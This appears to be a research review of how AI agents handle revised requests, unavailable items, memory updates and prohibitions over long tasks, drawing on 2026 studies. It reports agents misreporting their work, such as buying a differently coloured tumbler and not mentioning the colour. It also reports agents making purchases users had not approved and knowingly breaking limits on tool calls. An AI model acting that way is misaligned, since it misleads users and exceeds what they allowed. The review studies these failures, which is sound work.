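| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models invented a trick where none was needed. To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they could recite, but less likely to solve their altered versions. None of the nine models used extended reasoning in this test, so the results do not show whether current models would still return to the familiar answer when they reason.

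### Ruling out the usual method or naming a better one

A physics test from November 2026 suggests that reasoning now helps the strongest models. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, wrote problems on 72 topics in atmospheric and environmental science, each with a standard formula that works only under certain conditions. For example, a simple proportional rule gives the warming effect of a small rise in carbon dioxide, but for a doubling it gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic formula gives 3.71.

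Accuracy fell by 13 to 57 percentage points across 16 configurations of open-weight models when one changed condition made the standard formula invalid. A model that still used the formula would get a specific wrong number, and between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of that number.

Ran and colleagues then added one of two hints. Warning that the standard formula did not hold recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points, while stating the correct formula closed most of the gap. In a separate check, DeepSeek V4 Flash both solved the problem and judged whether the standard formula was valid. Judging the formula invalid did not stop the model from using it. In those cases, 53% of its wrong answers matched the standard formula, compared with 52% when it had judged the formula valid.

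In a user's request, the closest equivalent to the warning is "not the usual side", and to the correct formula, "salad instead". The comparison supports naming the replacement, but it probably exaggerates the benefit for everyday orders, because some models may not have known the correct formula, whereas any agent can think of another side dish.

On 46 related problems, GPT-5.4 scored 71% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% without reasoning, while every frontier model tested with reasoning scored between 97% and 99%. Strong models may still make such errors on other questions. In *BrainBench* (2026), Claude Opus with reasoning had the best score on questions that invite a wrong default assumption, at 87%. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that several models recommended switching doors in the Monty Hall problem, a well-known game-show puzzle, even when it was altered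 to make switching the wrong choice.

### Code that departs from the usual style

In the puzzles and physics problems, the model has to notice for itself that the usual answer no longer works. But programmers often give direct instructions, such as which library to use and which to avoid. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) tested such instructions on 12 programming tasks with six rules each. In each task, four rules suited the way models usually write code, and two went against it. In each run, one agent planned the program, a second wrote it and a third reviewed it.

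Across 247 complete runs, the programs followed 99.8% of the rules that matched the usual style and 90.5% of those that conflicted with it. Writing the rules as full sentences rather than short tags made no measurable difference.

The gap of about nine percentage points is an average over very different rules. Of the 47 failures, 36 involved styling rules in two web-page tasks. In one task, 19 of 21 programs put styling directly into the page's elements, which the instructions forbade. In the other, one rule required a styling method that needed a separate file, while another rule allowed only a single file. Some of the failures there may be due to this conflict more than to habit.

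Tang then tested eight other bans on a Claude Opus model. The model obeyed seven of them every time, including one on a very common way of formatting text in Python. It broke the eighth, a ban on the urllib library, in all nine attempts. Its programs avoided urllib for connecting to websites, but still used part of it to split up web addresses. Tang suggests that a ban on a whole library may be broader and more prone to errors than a ban on one part of it.

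The reviewing agents were also too lenient. When they disagreed with the automatic check, they missed a violation 29 times and wrongly reported one 11 times. An agent that returns to a habit may therefore miss the mistake when it reviews its own work.

### When the request changes during the conversation

Users often revise a request before the agent acts on it. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned ordinary test tasks into conversations in which a simulated user adds, withdraws and replaces requirements. The tasks included programming, mathematics, database queries and tool calls. A replacement works like the substitution in the burger meal.

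The outdated information in the conversations is either a value that the user later replaces, such as the programming language, or a requirement that the user later withdraws. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the task's score. At the end, the user asks for the answer without restating what they want after all the changes.

The table shows the share of 125 tasks that each model solved completely. Conversations with few changes averaged about one replaced value and 0.6 withdrawn requirements, while those with many changes averaged about 2.2 replaced values and 2.5 withdrawn requirements. These averages come from a larger set of conversations built in the same way.

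| Model | Request stated once | Few changes | Some changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 31.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 59.2% | 28.8% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| HY3 | 59.2% | 32.8% | 30.4% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
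| GLM 5.2 | 57.6% | 36.8% | 30.4% | 23.2% |

Full marks were almost impossible to get on 42 of the tasks, which asked for summaries or descriptions of data. So the scores of about 60% for requests stated once are close to the practical maximum. Even a few changes lowered every model's score by 19 to 30 percentage points.

Conversations with more changes were also longer, so the researchers tested the effect of length separately with Qwen3.5 122B. The user stated the final request at the start and then sent neutral messages until the conversation had as many turns as one with changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for conversations with neutral messages, and 0.469 for the matching conversations with changes. Length alone therefore explains little of the drop. On the 21 tool-call tasks, the score stayed at 0.952 with neutral messages but fell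 to 0.667 when the request changed.

Agents often correctly dropped requirements that the user had withdrawn. A common error in tool calls was putting a replacement value in the wrong field. In the burger meal example, this would mean removing the fries but entering the salad as a topping.

### StateForge and the limits of keeping track

Zhang and colleagues built StateForge to keep a written record of the current request. It works in four steps:

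1. After each user message, a language model called the tracker updates the list of current requirements.
2. If the user withdraws or replaces an item, the tracker removes it along with any conclusions that depended on it.
3. The program inserts the updated list between the earlier conversation and the user's latest message, where the agent reads it just before answering.
4. A final check compares the answer's format with what the user asked for and can make the agent try again.

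The second step matters because an agent may already have acted on the old request. Suppose a user wants lunch for eight and the agent concludes that it needs two platters. If the user then reduces the party to four and the agent updates only the number of guests, the plan would still include two platters.

The researchers compared StateForge with other methods, again using Qwen3.5 122B on the 125 tasks. The conversations had a medium number of changes.

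| What the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final request stated once | 0.778 |
| Changing conversation | 0.367 |
| Changing conversation, shortened by a running summary | 0.354 |
| Changing conversation, shortened by two-stage compression | 0.392 |
| Changing conversation plus StateForge's record | 0.467 |
| Changing conversation plus the correct final request | 0.549 |

The changes lowered the score by 0.411. Supplying the correct final request recovered 0.182 of that, or 44%. Losing track of the request therefore explains less than half of the drop. The remaining 0.229 persisted even when the agent had the correct request.

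Outdated text in the prompt is the most likely cause. The agent still had the whole conversation in its prompt, including the replaced values, the withdrawn requirements and its own earlier responses. Extra text did little harm in the control with neutral messages, which contained nothing outdated. A list of requirements may also be harder to work from than the original task, which could explain part of the remaining loss.

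Having a model recap the conversation before answering may work as well as StateForge's more elaborate record. In a second run, StateForge scored 0.428, while the recap scored 0.403 or 0.441, depending on the wording. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The tracker can be much smaller than the agent. One with 9 billion parameters performed about as well as one with 122 billion, but trackers with 2 and 4 billion did clearly worse.

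Repeating the whole request at the end may be simpler still. In 100 simulated delivery, restaurant and travel tasks, the agent's partial-credit score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when the request changed, but was 0.720 when the user restated the final request in the closing messages. However, the agent completely solved 19% of the tasks in all three conditions.

### The same words, before and after they stop applying

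To test whether an old value influences the agent's choice, researchers have to separate its effect from that of the surrounding text. Dokme and Heck (2026) did this in *Lost with a Map* with eight open models, creating 214 pairs of conversations for each model about bookings such as hotels and restaurants. Both conversations in a pair contained the old value in the same words and at the same position. They differed only in a closing phrase, which determined whether the old value still applied or a new one had replaced it. For example, a user might first ask for a hotel in the north and later mention the south, then end by either keeping the north or switching to the south.

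The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the old value over the new one:

support for the old value = log P(old value) − log P(new value)

They then prevented each model from attending to the old mention. Averaged across the models, support fell by 14.66 when the old value still applied and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it. Hiding random text of the same length had almost no effect. The models relied on the old mention much less after the user replaced the value, but a drop of 6.31 still changes the ratio between the two probabilities by a factor of about 550.

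That number alone does not show that the old mention causes errors. Mentioning a value tends to make a model more likely to use it, but the model can still choose correctly if the new value has more support. Dokme and Heck therefore examined searches in which a model had used an outdated value. When they hid the old mention and reran the same step, Qwen 7B corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) and Llama 8B corrected 47 of 121 (39%). Hiding unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%. In the cases fixed by hiding the old mention, the model already had enough information to search correctly, and the old mention caused the error.

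The new value's advantage also faded as the conversation continued. Immediately after a change, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old mention. An agent that correctly confirms a change may therefore still use the old value several messages later.

Larger models did better. Dokme and Heck counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right value in both conversations, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. Qwen 7B did so in 2.7% of pairs and Llama 70B in 72.1%. The study did not include the largest commercial models, but those models' losses in Zhang and colleagues' test show that the problem persists at larger sizes.

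Dokme and Heck also built a program that corrects a search before it runs. It uses the model's internal vectors to determine which search fields to fill in, then takes the latest supported values from the user's messages. Across five models, the share of searches that were exactly right rose from 31.8% to 62.1%, but the share of completed tasks rose only from 27.2% to 37.1%.

A more direct remedy is to delete the old text. In *Mutable Transcripts*, Barry and Hines (2026) built a chat program that lets a user apply a correction to the entire conversation. If the user changes a year from 2021 to 2022, the program rewrites the earlier messages and answers to match. Seventeen people who tried it preferred it to ordinary chat, but the study did not test whether the model's later answers were more accurate.

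### When the latest mention is the wrong one

Agents that serve the same person for weeks often store facts in a separate memory. Always replacing older facts with the latest mention is not a safe way to keep that memory current. In one case from *Ground Truth First* (2026), a memory system had stored a permanent allergy in a field for the user's state of health. When the user caught a cold, the system overwrote the allergy. An agent relying on that memory could order food that makes the user ill.

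*Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) sets five conditions for discarding an old fact. The new remark must concern the same subject, attribute and scope, be incompatible with the old fact, and describe something that is already true, which excludes plans, wishes and questions. If a user's usual side is fries, neither "maybe I should start ordering salad" nor "my daughter always has salad" changes the stored side. *DuplexLedger* (2026) applies a similar principle to voice agents, where a later mention of the same item replaces the stored value only if the system classifies it as an update.

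Memory systems that do not mark replaced facts often return them. In *TASK Memory* (2026), Qwen3 8B gave the outdated value for 53% of revised facts when nothing linked old facts to their replacements. When the model judged which facts replaced which, the figure fell to 9%. A cruder rule that used only the memory's address wrongly treated 47% of the memories in a collection about a single subject as outdated. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that one version of a memory system gave the model both the current value and a replaced one 94.7% of the time, leaving the model to choose between them.

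*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several misleading rules, such as trusting the latest value or the one mentioned most often. Some of its 234 scenarios contain temporary exceptions that have ended. A user with a weekly food budget of €100 might raise it to €150 for the holidays. In January, €150 is the latest figure, but €100 applies again. Other scenarios include a change that seems to affect an earlier decision but does not. *TWIST* (2026), a proposed test of conversational memory, likewise includes pairs of facts that look like an update although both are true.

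DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the correct current answer to 14.9% of Fan and colleagues' questions when it had the entire conversation in its prompt and reasoning switched off. In 64.0% it gave the wrong answer that the scenario was designed to elicit. The researchers' own system, StateMem, records each fact separately, marks facts that later ones replace and withholds the replaced facts from the model. With StateMem, correct answers rose to 36.3% and the targeted errors fell to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues treat this improvement as an upper limit because they designed StateMem around the same kinds of mistakes that the test covers.

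Marking replaced facts produced most of the gain. StateMem also flags every conclusion that depended on a changed fact, much as StateForge removes such conclusions. In the longer conversations, this flagging lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on questions where the earlier decision still stood.

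## How well do ordering and shopping agents handle changed items and substitutes?

Small specialised models now turn about seven in eight written pizza orders into exactly the right record, and with a suitable output format they seldom get a request like "no onions" wrong. Agents have more trouble when the item a customer wants is unavailable. Some keep searching, some leave the item out, and at least one bought a different version without mentioning it. It is still unknown how often agents do the last of these.

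### From a sentence to an order record

A program called a semantic parser converts the customer's sentence into the fields of an order. The PIZZA collection, which Arkoudas and colleagues released in 2022, tests this step. In its notation, "one medium-size pizza with peppers and ham but no onions" becomes:

`(ORDER (PIZZAORDER (NUMBER 1) (SIZE MEDIUM) (TOPPING PEPPERS) (TOPPING HAM) (NOT (TOPPING ONIONS))))`

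The `NOT` encloses a single topping, so it cannot cancel the pizza. If a parser drops only the `NOT`, it turns the exclusion into a request for onions. If it drops the whole entry, the error matters only when the pizza normally comes with onions.

Arkoudas and colleagues generated about 2.5 million training orders from a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences, and collected 1,357 test orders from people. The main score is exact match, which counts an order as correct only if every item, size, quantity and topping is right. The grammar alone parsed 68.0% of the test orders correctly, and the best neural model, BART, parsed 78.6%. The average order contained 5.4 pieces of information, so if errors were independent, BART's score would mean about 96% accuracy on each piece.

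A parser may also face a menu it has never seen. In *Cross-TOP* (2022), Guenon des Mesnards, Rubino and colleagues trained a parser on orders for pizza, burritos and sandwiches, then tested it on burgers and coffee. Their program searched the new menu for entries resembling the customer's words and added them to the model's input. It also looked for negations such as "without" and "hold the". The parser got 73% of the burger orders and 55% of the coffee orders exactly right. Without the menu entries, its accuracy fell by 46 percentage points on burgers and 23 on coffee. Neither study reports a separate score for negated toppings.

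### How the output format affects "no onions"

Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, returned to the PIZZA test and did count negation errors. They separated failures that software can detect, such as unreadable output, from silent errors, in which a valid but wrong order goes through. They trained two small models to write the same orders in six formats. The table shows three of those formats for the larger model, Qwen3.5-0.8B.

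| Format | Sign of a negation | Exactly right | Silently wrong | Unreadable | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIZZA's nested brackets | `NOT` | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Short symbols | `!` | 79.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Plain words | `no` | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

In the plain-word format, a pepperoni pizza with extra cheese is written as `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni`. The symbol format has the same structure and almost the same length, so length cannot explain the difference between them.

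The model made a silent negation error in 2.0% of orders written in nested brackets and 0.2% of those written in plain words. These errors include negations that the model lost, added or attached to the wrong item. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in the plain-word format the model writes "no onions" as customers say it, whereas in the other formats it must translate the phrase into a code.

Both percentages are shares of all orders, many of which contain no negation. If one order in ten contained a negation, an error rate of 2.0% would mean errors in a fifth of those orders. The overall drop in silent errors between plain words and nested brackets was 5.8 percentage points, but about four of those points became unreadable output and fewer than two became correct orders. Unreadable output is still better than a silent error, because software can ask the customer to repeat an order it cannot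 read.

The study tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters. A much larger model may handle all of the formats equally well.

In *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) then ran one of the plain-word models inside a web browser. It got 1,197 of the 1,357 test orders exactly right, refused 27 and produced unreadable output for 84. The other 49 were silent errors. One order lost its cola, and in another, two pizzas became one with "small" as a topping.

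### Corrections, shared orders and speech

Customers also correct themselves halfway through an order. PIZZA's training data contains no such corrections, and an earlier model turned "a pizza with cheese, wait no cheese, only tomato sauce" into an order with both cheese and no cheese. So Ahmed and colleagues added artificial corrections to the training data. Some swapped or withdrew an item, and others included a correcting phrase but left the order unchanged.

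They then tested 600 orders with correction phrases the models had not seen. Depending on the format, Qwen applied the correction properly in 80% to 88% of cases but got the whole order right in only 63% to 75%. It scored five to nine points higher on phrases from its training data, so it had partly learned particular wordings. The cheese order was correct in all 60 runs that used the full training collection.

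When several people order together, the agent must also work out whose food an exclusion applies to. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents with more than one speaker, includes a takeaway order for two. Liu Fang, who has an allergy, wants steamed sea bass without peanuts, and Zhiqiang wants kung pao chicken, which normally contains peanuts. GPT-Audio limited the exclusion to Liu Fang's dish. MiMo-Audio 7B applied it to the entire order and swapped the two customers' dishes in its tool call. Its reply to them assigned the dishes correctly, so they would have had no reason to object.

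Speech recognition can introduce errors before the agent reads the request. *StarDrinks* (2026) contains spoken English and Korean drink orders, with options such as "no condensed milk" and "no tea". The speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 9.2% in English and 22.9% in Korean. These rates cover all words, so they do not show how often Whisper missed a "no". An agent that receives "condensed milk" instead of "no condensed milk" cannot tell that a word is missing.

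### What drive-through restaurants have shown

Drive-through ordering adds traffic noise and impatient customers to these difficulties. McDonald's ended its trial of automated order-taking with IBM in 2024, and Taco Bell began reassessing its use of voice agents in 2025. Neither decision is evidence of how well the systems handled changes to an item.

There appears to be no public, independent measurement of how often drive-through agents get requests such as "no onions" wrong, or how often human staff do on the same orders. Companies' own accuracy figures are hard to interpret without a definition of a correct order.

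### When the item is unavailable

An agent needs more than a perfect record of the order when the shop has run out of an item. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models control of a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and the activity history of a fictional user, Jordan Avery. A language model played Avery and answered the agents' questions. The 130 tasks omitted details that the agents had to infer from the history or ask about.

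In 13 of the tasks, Avery's preferred option was unavailable. The agent was supposed to notice this, tell Avery, and then either buy an acceptable alternative or stop. Ning and colleagues describe three ways in which agents failed:

- **Substituting silently.** Avery asked for a replacement for a worn insulated tumbler. The old one was cream, and Avery would have accepted black. The agent suspected that cream was out of stock, but pressed "Buy Now" while the app had a colour called Rose Quartz selected. It then reported that it had reordered the tumbler and did not mention the colour.
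- **Continuing to search.** Avery wanted the same ribeye steak as in an earlier order and would have accepted a strip steak from another shop. The agent tried ten different searches and reached its limit of 50 steps with an empty cart.
- **Leaving the item out.** An agent restocking Avery's groceries found no mandarin orange chicken and moved on to the next item. It neither asked about a replacement nor considered the grilled chicken strips that Avery would have accepted.

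The tumbler was the right product in the right size, and the agent's report was true but didn't mention the colour. Avery would have found out about the colour only by checking the order or opening the parcel.

Ning and colleagues do not report how often any of these failures occurred, so the tumbler case shows only that silent substitution happens. With 13 tasks, even a complete count would give only a rough estimate.

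Agents asked more questions when an item was out of stock, 2.3 times as many as their average across all tasks. That still amounted to only roughly one question for every two tasks, up from about one for every five. In the other tasks, nothing visibly blocked the agent, and it had to notice for itself that there was a choice to make.

Across the whole test, Claude Opus 5 met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the requested actions but got only 47.7% of the tasks entirely right. No agent asked for more than about 44% of the details that only Avery could supply. Some accepted the app's defaults, such as the travel dates for a flight. Ning and colleagues made these details differ from the defaults where they could, so accepting a default would probably cause fewer errors in ordinary use.

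Agents also made fewer correct choices than usual when Avery's request contradicted an old habit, such as when someone who normally takes cheap rides asks for a premium one. They were no worse at carrying out the actions.

Asking questions before starting raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 completed correctly from 39.2% to 53.8%, but the share of its requests for information that were new and necessary fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. Early questions also come before the agent has checked what is in stock, so to prepare for a missing item, it would have to ask the user for a second choice in advance.

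### Fallbacks that the customer gives in advance

Some customers say in advance which substitute they want. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (Tao, Tao and Wang, 2026) discusses a simulated customer who wants to exchange a thermostat and a keyboard. The customer wants the new keyboard to have clicky switches, coloured RGB lighting and a full-size layout, or no backlight if the shop doesn't have one like that.

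The clicky RGB keyboard is out of stock, and the customer has already chosen a full-size clicky keyboard without a backlight as the fallback. The shop has that one for $269.16. It also has one with a white backlight for $244.91, which is cheaper and may look closer to the original request because it lights up. According to Tao and colleagues, an ordinary agent first tries to order the unavailable keyboard, then loses track of the fallback and either picks a wrong model, such as the white-backlit one, or forgets the thermostat.

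Like StateForge, their method keeps a written record of what the customer wants, but it also stores the facts returned by the shop's tools. When the stock data rules out the first choice, the method marks that goal as blocked and activates the fallback. In the example, the agent then asks the customer to confirm both exchanges.

In the printed conversation, however, the agent offers the keyboard without a backlight "per your fallback preference" before the customer has mentioned any fallback. The preference appears in the instructions for the simulated customer. The example shows how the record works, but it is poor evidence that an agent can understand and remember a fallback from conversation.

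Across all the simulated shop tasks, the method modestly improved GPT-5.5's results. Its average score rose from 77.5% to 80.5%, and the share of tasks the model solved in all four attempts rose from 46.0% to 51.0%. Tao and colleagues do not score tasks with fallbacks separately. When they removed the part of the method that tracks constraints, GPT-4.1's average across shop and airline tasks fell only from 67.0% to 66.0%.

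### Fallbacks that the agent must ask for

More often, the customer has an acceptable second choice but has not mentioned it. *ACCORD* (2026) tests such cases in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. In one, the simulated user wants strawberry protein powder but would settle for vanilla, and says so only after the agent reports that strawberry is unavailable. The agent gets full credit for the preference if its purchase matches the fallback.

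The table compares these preferences with others that the user also leaves unmentioned but the agent can satisfy. Scores run from 0 to 1 and cover only runs that ended in a purchase or booking.

| Model | Shopping: first choice available | Shopping: fallback needed | Travel: first choice available | Travel: fallback needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
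| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

In travel, every model did much worse when it needed the fallback. The gap was smaller in shopping, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with fallbacks.

Luck probably explains part of that difference. DeepSeek V3.2 said nothing to the user in at least half of its completed shopping runs, so it could not have learned the fallback in those runs. It still scored 0.67, presumably because it often bought an acceptable product by chance. The travel scenarios guard against this by including an option that meets all the user's other preferences but not the fallback, so the travel scores are better evidence of whether agents negotiate a substitute.

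A second prompt, which made the models decide before each step whether to ask the user or act, helped little. Claude's score for travel fallbacks stayed at 0.61, while DeepSeek asked so many questions that it finished only 57% of the travel tasks, down from 100%. All five models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so current agents may do better.

### When may an agent substitute without asking?

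Customers differ in how much freedom they want to give an agent. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to imagine that an agent was shopping for them. The participants saw descriptions of clothes and hotel rooms that included the price, the return policy and how well the product suited them. For each case they judged, they chose the most the agent could do without checking with them. There were 270 cases, and most received four or five judgements.

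None of the cases involved an out-of-stock item. The closest equivalent is a product that fits the request but poorly matches the shopper's taste, as many substitutes would.

| Offer | Do not buy | Ask first | Buy automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is favourable | 6% | 52% | 41% |
| Poor match for the shopper's taste | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Unexplained bargain from an unrated seller | 39% | 37% | 24% |

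Even when everything was favourable, most judgements did not allow the agent to buy without asking. For the poor match, 71% of judgements did not allow it, yet the 16 models in the study bought without asking in 89% of such cases. The standard prompt described the purchase as delegated and discouraged interruptions, which pushed the models towards buying. However, they almost never bought when the price exceeded the shopper's stated maximum.

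The participants often disagreed with one another, and they gave agents more freedom with hotels than with clothes. They came from the researchers' own network, two were or later became co-authors, and no real money was at stake, so the percentages are a rough guide to what customers want. The results are consistent with a much larger survey that Shimizu and colleagues cite, in which 74% of 25,590 people would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

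These judgements suggest a cautious rule for substitutes. If the customer has named a fallback and it is available at an acceptable price, the agent already has permission to buy it. If the customer has refused replacements, the agent should leave the item out. Avery's grocery history contains both "no replacement" for ice cream cones and "refund only" for eggs, so instructions can vary within a single order. Otherwise, the agent should normally ask, because most participants wanted a say even when the product suited them. If it buys a substitute, it should report how the product differs from the one requested. Mentioning the tumbler's colour would at least have given Avery a chance to cancel.

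An agent that follows a fixed rule will still ask some people for confirmation too often. Shimizu and colleagues found that they could use 30 to 40 of a person's judgements to predict whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in a new case, with a typical accuracy of 79%. They also turned each participant's judgements into a short list of instructions, such as to confirm first when an item is not returnable, and added it to the models' prompts. GPT-5.5 then bought the item anyway in 17% of the cases where the participant had not allowed an automatic purchase, down from 51%. The instructions came from the same cases used to test them, so the improvement may be smaller for new purchases.

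## Do prohibitions hold during long tasks?

An agent that repairs software or sorts an inbox may take dozens of steps after the user says what to leave alone, and some prohibitions lose their effect along the way. In one 2026 test, a model obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of conversations at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, although it still obeyed most of the other bans. Agents also often knowingly break rules that prevent them from finishing a task.

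### Eight rules in a long conversation

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in 4,416 simulated conversations in which the model investigated a fault in a web application, using tools to read files, run commands and search logs. In the second message, the user told the model to read a policy file with eight rules. Three rules required the model to begin every response with "STATUS:", end it with "[AUDIT-OK]" and include the incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, code blocks, headings marked with #, the first person and the word "however".

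The user then assigned a few specific tasks and, in the longer conversations, kept telling the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident. A program searched this report for the required and forbidden text, so no language model had to judge it. Most combinations of model, length and condition had 30 conversations.

These are the shares of reports in which Mistral Large 3 obeyed each rule in the basic version of the test:

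| Turn of the report | No bullet points | No code blocks | Other three prohibitions | Three requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 93% | 90–100% | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 73% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| 16 | 33% | 77% | 93–100% | 93–100% |
| 20 | 27% | 80% | 93–100% | 97–100% |
| 25 | 20% | 53% | 87–100% | 100% |

Compliance with two of the requirements stayed at 100%, and compliance with the third never fell below 93%. Compliance collapsed for the ban on bullet points and weakened for the ban on code blocks, but the model followed the other three prohibitions almost as reliably as the requirements. The bans on bullet points and code blocks were probably followed less reliably because they went against the model's strongest habits. Models often use both in technical reports, but they can easily avoid the word "however".

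Models still broke the ban on bullet points even though the policy told them to use numbered lists instead, which makes the rule a substitution. The check was strict, counting even one line that started with a hyphen or an asterisk as a violation. Gamage did not adjust for the length of the reports, so if longer conversations produced longer reports, the model had more chances to break the rule.

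### How general is the decline?

Gamage recorded results for each rule separately in only four of the 12 models. According to statistical tests, Mistral Large 3, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 120B broke prohibitions more often than requirements. Gemma 4 31B showed no such difference and broke a rule in only two of its 363 conversations.

Only Mistral's individual results support a general difference between prohibitions and requirements. The table shows violation rates averaged over all rules and all six lengths, again in the basic version.

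| Model | Prohibitions broken | Requirements broken |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 15% | 21% |
| Nemotron 120B | 9% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% |

Qwen's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10% as the conversation went on, and Mistral's fell similarly. Qwen always obeyed two of the requirements but left out "[AUDIT-OK]" in more than half of its reports, even in the shortest conversations. Nemotron was worst at the requirements at turn 5 and improved later. So two models clearly became worse at obeying a ban on a common habit, but these results don't show that models generally follow requirements better than prohibitions.

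For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke any rule. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every conversation, while GPT-4.1 showed no steady trend.

To find out what caused the failures, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens describing 20 cloud-computing tools to some conversations. At turn 5, Qwen's compliance with the ban on bullet points dropped from 60% to 10%. Mistral's dropped from 73% to 50%, but from turn 10 onwards the descriptions made little difference.

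A third version of the test replaced the cloud descriptions with similarly long ones about monitoring equipment. If only length mattered, both sets would have done equal harm. Gamage ran this version on only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The content of the cloud descriptions, rather than their length, accounted for 62% of the additional failures in Gemini and all of them in Llama. However, there were no separate results for prohibitions for either model, and across the whole study the number of tokens predicted failure better than the number of turns, so the relative importance of length and content remains unclear.

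Gamage suggests that the policy receives less and less attention as text accumulates after it. The study accessed the models through APIs, so it could not measure attention directly. The models may also be imitating their earlier responses. Every response that starts with "STATUS:" gives the model an example to follow, whereas a response without bullet points leaves no visible pattern to copy. Once the model has used bullet points, its history contains examples of breaking the rule. Giving the model a history of perfectly obedient responses would help separate the two explanations, but Gamage did not try this.

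*SEQUOR* (2026), a test with more realistic constraints, found a milder decline. Accuracy fell by up to 12% over 50 turns in three setups, including one where models had to follow a single constraint and one where the user replaced constraints. It fell faster when the user kept adding constraints.

Gamage worked alone, and many of the models tested were already old, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o. The study uses formatting rules as a proxy for more serious prohibitions, and Gamage notes that nobody has tested whether those weaken at the same rate. A ban on bullet points applies to every line of every response, while "don't delete the archive" matters only at the few moments when deleting it is an option.

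### Does repeating the rule help?

Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before a model's compliance with them falls to 50%. For the ban on bullet points, this happens at about turn 11 for Mistral and turn 7 for Qwen. Gamage states in the paper's summary that repetition restores compliance, but reports no experiment in which anyone repeated the rules. The 50% threshold is also lenient, since Mistral had already broken the ban in more than a quarter of conversations at turn 5.

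Other studies provide little direct evidence. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that includes the user's standing instructions in every input. In one sample conversation, the user asked for every response to begin with the letter "r". This system and an ordinary one both obeyed at turn 1 and failed at turn 4, but only the system that repeated the instruction obeyed at turn 10. This is a single example, and it tests a requirement rather than a prohibition.

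*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports a larger test in which models developed ideas over several turns. The models recalled constraints better than they obeyed them, even when they were warned about violations. After each of the first five turns, a second model checked the constraints and, if it found a clear violation, inserted a warning that named the broken constraint. Of the constraints the second model flagged at one turn, it flagged 52.9% again at the next. That figure cannot show whether the warnings helped a little, because a model is more likely to break a constraint it has already broken.

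*Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) cites earlier work that measured how often models accurately restate a constraint while violating it. Training can widen this gap between stating a constraint and obeying it. In *StateWise* (2026), small models learned to keep an almost perfect written record of which constraints applied, but the training did not teach them to obey those constraints. A reminder is most useful when the model has lost track of a rule, and adds little when the model can already recite it.

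### Limits on the number of tool calls

Some prohibitions limit how much an agent may do, as in "make no more than ten searches". The agent has to keep count, and the rule becomes relevant only near the end. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks with an average of seven types of constraint each. The constraints included caps on tool calls, rules about the order of calls, and requirements for the answer's length and format.

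Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 86.8%. These rates cover all the constraints, so the rate for limits on tool use alone cannot be higher. The resource limit that models broke most often was the cap on total calls. Ye and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for completing tasks by trial and error, which encourages extra calls. Reasoning did not reliably help. When GPT-5.1 reasoned, it broke limits on particular tools less often but exceeded the cap on total calls more often.

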